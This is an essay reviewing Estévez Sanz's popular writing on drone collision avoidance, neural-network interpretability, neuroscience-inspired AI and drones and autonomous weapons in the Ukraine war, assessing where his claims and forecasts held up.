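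Estévez Sanz has written in Spanish about drones in the Ukraine war. Fundación Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms company's foundation, published one version in its magazine *Telos*. The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, published a slightly shorter version, *Drones, un aliado bélico inesperado*, on 16 May 2023.

This is a small body of work, and only the last two English articles are mainly about AI. He has probably written more. His website has sections for posts and talks alongside *Quadrotors*, and the University of the Basque Country's *New low-cost technology to prevent drone collision* (2024) calls him a science populariser because of his blog.

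That university article also quotes him at length on his collision-avoidance system. Each drone carries a red card and a camera. The software measures how much of the camera's picture is red, and whether most of the red is in the left or right half. More red means the other drone is closer. Once the amount passes a threshold, the drone moves away from the redder side. When two drones meet head-on, slightly offset, each appears on the same side of the other's picture, so both move to their own right or both to their own left, and they pass without exchanging messages. A red object in the background, such as an awning, could presumably cause errors. Estévez reports successful tests with commercial drones but calls the work "a small step towards fully autonomous navigation".

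### What is hard to understand about neural networks

In *What does the “we don’t understand how artificial intelligence takes decisions” statement mean?*, published in Mapping Ignorance, Estévez responds to a series of headlines by asking what exactly engineers do not understand if they can write the algorithms and build working applications.

He starts with a network that has one hidden layer, using a figure from Michael Nielsen's textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. For an input x, each hidden neuron computes

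h = σ(wx + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the weight, b is the bias, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The output adds up the hidden neurons, each multiplied by a further weight v:

F(x) = v₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + v_Nσ(w_Nx + b_N)

Estévez answers the headlines with the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function f on a bounded interval and any margin of error, however small, a neural network with enough hidden neurons can be given weights and biases that keep its output F(x) within that margin of f(x) throughout the interval. He dates the proof for the sigmoid to 1989.

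The one-input case shows why. If w is very large, the sigmoid jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 near x = −b/w, so each neuron supplies one step, and its output weight sets the step's height. Enough steps make a staircase that follows any continuous curve. For x² between 0 and 1, a staircase with ten flat sections of equal width can stay within 0.1 of the curve, and one with a hundred can stay within 0.01.

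Estévez writes that the tuning of the weights to fit any function "is exactly what scientists don't understand well". He says they know the mathematics but cannot predict how the network will change as it learns, because the possibilities are infinite.

The theorem does not support this conclusion. It guarantees that suitable weights exist but does not show whether training will find them or what they will mean. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, and nobody thinks polynomials are mysterious. An infinite number of possibilities is not enough to support the conclusion either. A straight line has infinitely many possible slopes, yet a short formula gives the one that best fits a set of points.

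Estévez also overstates the theorem when he writes that for any given function there is a network "whose output is that function". A finite sum of sigmoids can approximate a function with a sharp corner, such as |x|, arbitrarily closely, but can never equal it because the sum is smooth everywhere.

His stronger point is that deep learning uses networks with many hidden layers and many parameters to tune. The one-layer network above has 30 parameters if it has ten hidden neurons. A small network in Nielsen's book that recognizes handwritten digits has 23,860, and large language models have billions.

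A single weight in a neural network means little without the others. This makes a network harder to understand than a telephone directory, which can have millions of entries and still be readable because each entry makes sense on its own. If two hidden neurons swap places along with their weights, the network computes the same function, so ten hidden neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network does. To explain one decision, a researcher has to work out what groups of weights do together, and training does not label those groups.

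Researchers have made progress on that problem. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extracted millions of "features", patterns of activity spread across many neurons, from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of them matched recognisable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Knowing what the patterns represent is still a long way from explaining how they combine to produce an answer. But researchers made this progress even though the theorem is as true of today's networks as it was in 2017, so the theorem cannot be what made networks hard to interpret.

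Estévez ends by warning that the gap in understanding could lead to "undesirable results" or to learning that nobody planned. He gives no example, but a good one is from 2016, when Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, and it learned to detect snow.

The article drew three comments on the site, none of which challenges its argument. Two are links from other articles, one in Spanish and one in Basque, that call the claim in the headlines paradoxical. The third is from a reader who could not see one of the formulas.

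### The AI winter and neuroscience

Estévez moved from explaining to predicting in *The convergence of neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, an article for Mapping Ignorance. The article is undated, but it appears above the August 2017 one in his archive and is probably from late 2017 or 2018. He took many of its topics from its only reference, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 review by Demis Hassabis and colleagues at DeepMind.

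Some researchers were then warning of an "AI winter", which he defines as a period when scientists lose interest, institutions cut funding and the subject fades from public debate. He doubted that research would decline, and he was right, since none of these three things happened. In 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made capital investments of about $410 billion, much of it for AI, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). But he hedged by adding that "AI winter" could also describe the time AI and neuroscience would need to take the next step together, a definition loose enough to fit almost any outcome.

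He also wrote that "we are still ages from obtaining a general AI or more human-like systems". The claim about human-like systems has not held up well, since more than a billion people now use assistants that converse fluently on almost any subject. The claim about general AI depends on what counts as general. A single assistant can now write software, solve hard mathematical problems and translate between languages, which in 2017 took separate programs or a person. AI's abilities are still uneven, but "ages" looks like a poor estimate after less than a decade.

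His main forecast was that progress would come through neuroscience. He thought the brain could inspire new algorithms, and that finding an existing algorithm in the brain would be evidence that the algorithm belonged in a general intelligence. He set aside attempts by researchers such as Henry Markram to simulate a whole brain, and focused on engineers who wanted to reproduce only how the brain learns.

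His first example is reinforcement learning, which his research group had used on robots that drag hoses. He calls it inefficient because it needs hundreds or thousands of trials, but says it is a good model of how people learn to ride a bicycle. He expected that combining it with deep neural networks would help machines use past experience and plan. The method has since become central, and developers now use it to train language models, with rewards based on human ratings or on automatic checks of whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is right. These rewards come more from engineering than from the study of how children learn.

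He was right about attention too, though for a different reason from the one he gave. He described image-recognition programs that save computation by concentrating on part of a picture, as the eye does. The attention in today's language models, which only loosely resembles human attention, compares each piece of a text with the others to determine which ones matter for its meaning. It made the models far better, but it requires a lot of computation. In the standard form, a text of 1,000 pieces requires about a million comparisons, and one twice as long requires about four million.

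Another of his topics is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network that learns a new task loses an old one. He points to elastic weight consolidation, a method that makes the weights that mattered most for the old task harder to change. Suppose that a weight θ ended the first task at 2, and the second task alone would move it to 4. In a simplified version, the program minimises

(θ − 4)² + k(θ − 2)²

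where k measures how much the weight mattered to the first task. If k is 1/9, the weight moves to 3.8. If k is 9, it moves only to 2.2. Estévez describes the aim as learning different things "without losing any information", but the method is a compromise. When two tasks pull the same weight in different directions, at least one of them usually suffers.

His last example is learning from a few cases, as a child does with handwritten letters. Language models can now learn many new tasks from a few examples in the user's request. OpenAI demonstrated this ability in 2020 with GPT-3, and it came mainly from training a much larger network on much more text.

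The article's closing claim that neither science will be able to advance without the other has not held for AI. Neuroscience supplied some early ideas, but most of the progress since has come from larger networks, more data and more computing power. Even a sympathetic review, *Replication of Neurobiological Principles in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes AI models as inspired by neurobiology rather than as replicas of human thought. Estévez's account of AI's influence on neuroscience is better supported. He noted that machine learning had already changed how scientists analyse brain scans, make diagnoses and develop drugs.

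### Drones in Ukraine and autonomous weapons

Estévez wrote most directly about the regulation of AI in his 2023 article on the war in Ukraine. It opens on 24 February 2022, when Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, asked the public on Facebook to give their drones to experienced pilots. Volunteers had been adapting cheap hobby drones since 2014, because Ukraine had no modern military ones. The drones scouted, corrected artillery fire, dropped grenades and filmed videos for social media, and their buzzing kept enemy soldiers awake. Citing a 2022 report by RUSI, a British defence think tank, Estévez writes that about 90 per cent of the drones were destroyed and that a multirotor lasted three flights on average.

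He was sceptical that AI had much to do with it. In 2021 hundreds of headlines had reported that a drone had chosen and killed a person without human involvement. The manufacturer replied that this was impossible, and Estévez complains that its denial received much less coverage. He also quotes Juan Luis Chulilla, a Spanish expert on military technology, who says that armies often exaggerate and lie about what they can do. Both points cast doubt on the headlines, but a manufacturer also has an interest in denying that its product kills unsupervised.

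Estévez concluded that most probably none of the drones or robots in Ukraine had AI, though he admitted that secrecy on both sides ruled out firm claims. In *Telos*, the heading of this passage translates as "Artificial intelligence. Probably much ado about nothing", and the version in The Conversation drops the "probably".

The conclusion is hard to reconcile with his own account of military AI, which includes detecting obstacles by computer vision, because the DJI Mavic, one of the hobby drones he names, does that. His claim is more plausible if it means only that no drone was choosing its own targets or navigating a battlefield alone. It has also dated quickly, since drones in Ukraine increasingly carry software that locks on to a target the pilot has picked and steers the drone for the final stretch. This lets them hit the target even if jamming cuts the radio link.

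He expected the next military ambition to be swarms with a collective intelligence. In his example, the enemy shoots down one of a group of robots exploring an area, and the rest decide among themselves how to divide its share. People would have programmed the decision but could not predict it. He thought this would be as important a step for AI as the chatbots and image generators of 2023. His example is more modest than that, because a fixed rule could handle it. If five drones each search 20 square kilometres and one is lost, the rule can give each remaining drone another five, and anyone who knows the rule can predict the result. Prediction becomes difficult when each drone has to act on partial and changing information.

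Estévez points out that before autonomous weapons can be regulated, lawyers have to define them. He asks whether the term covers an anti-aircraft missile that picks its own target, a type of weapon that has existed for years. He writes that the major military powers, including the United States and China, oppose a ban because they expect autonomous weapons to give them a tactical advantage, save their soldiers' lives and cut costs. This simplifies China's position. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, although it defined them so narrowly that few real systems would qualify.

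Estévez does not say whether he would support a ban. He also does not discuss whether advanced AI could escape human control or cause a global catastrophe, either in this article or in the two English ones on AI. He ends with the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody can foresee why it will need changing, and by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.
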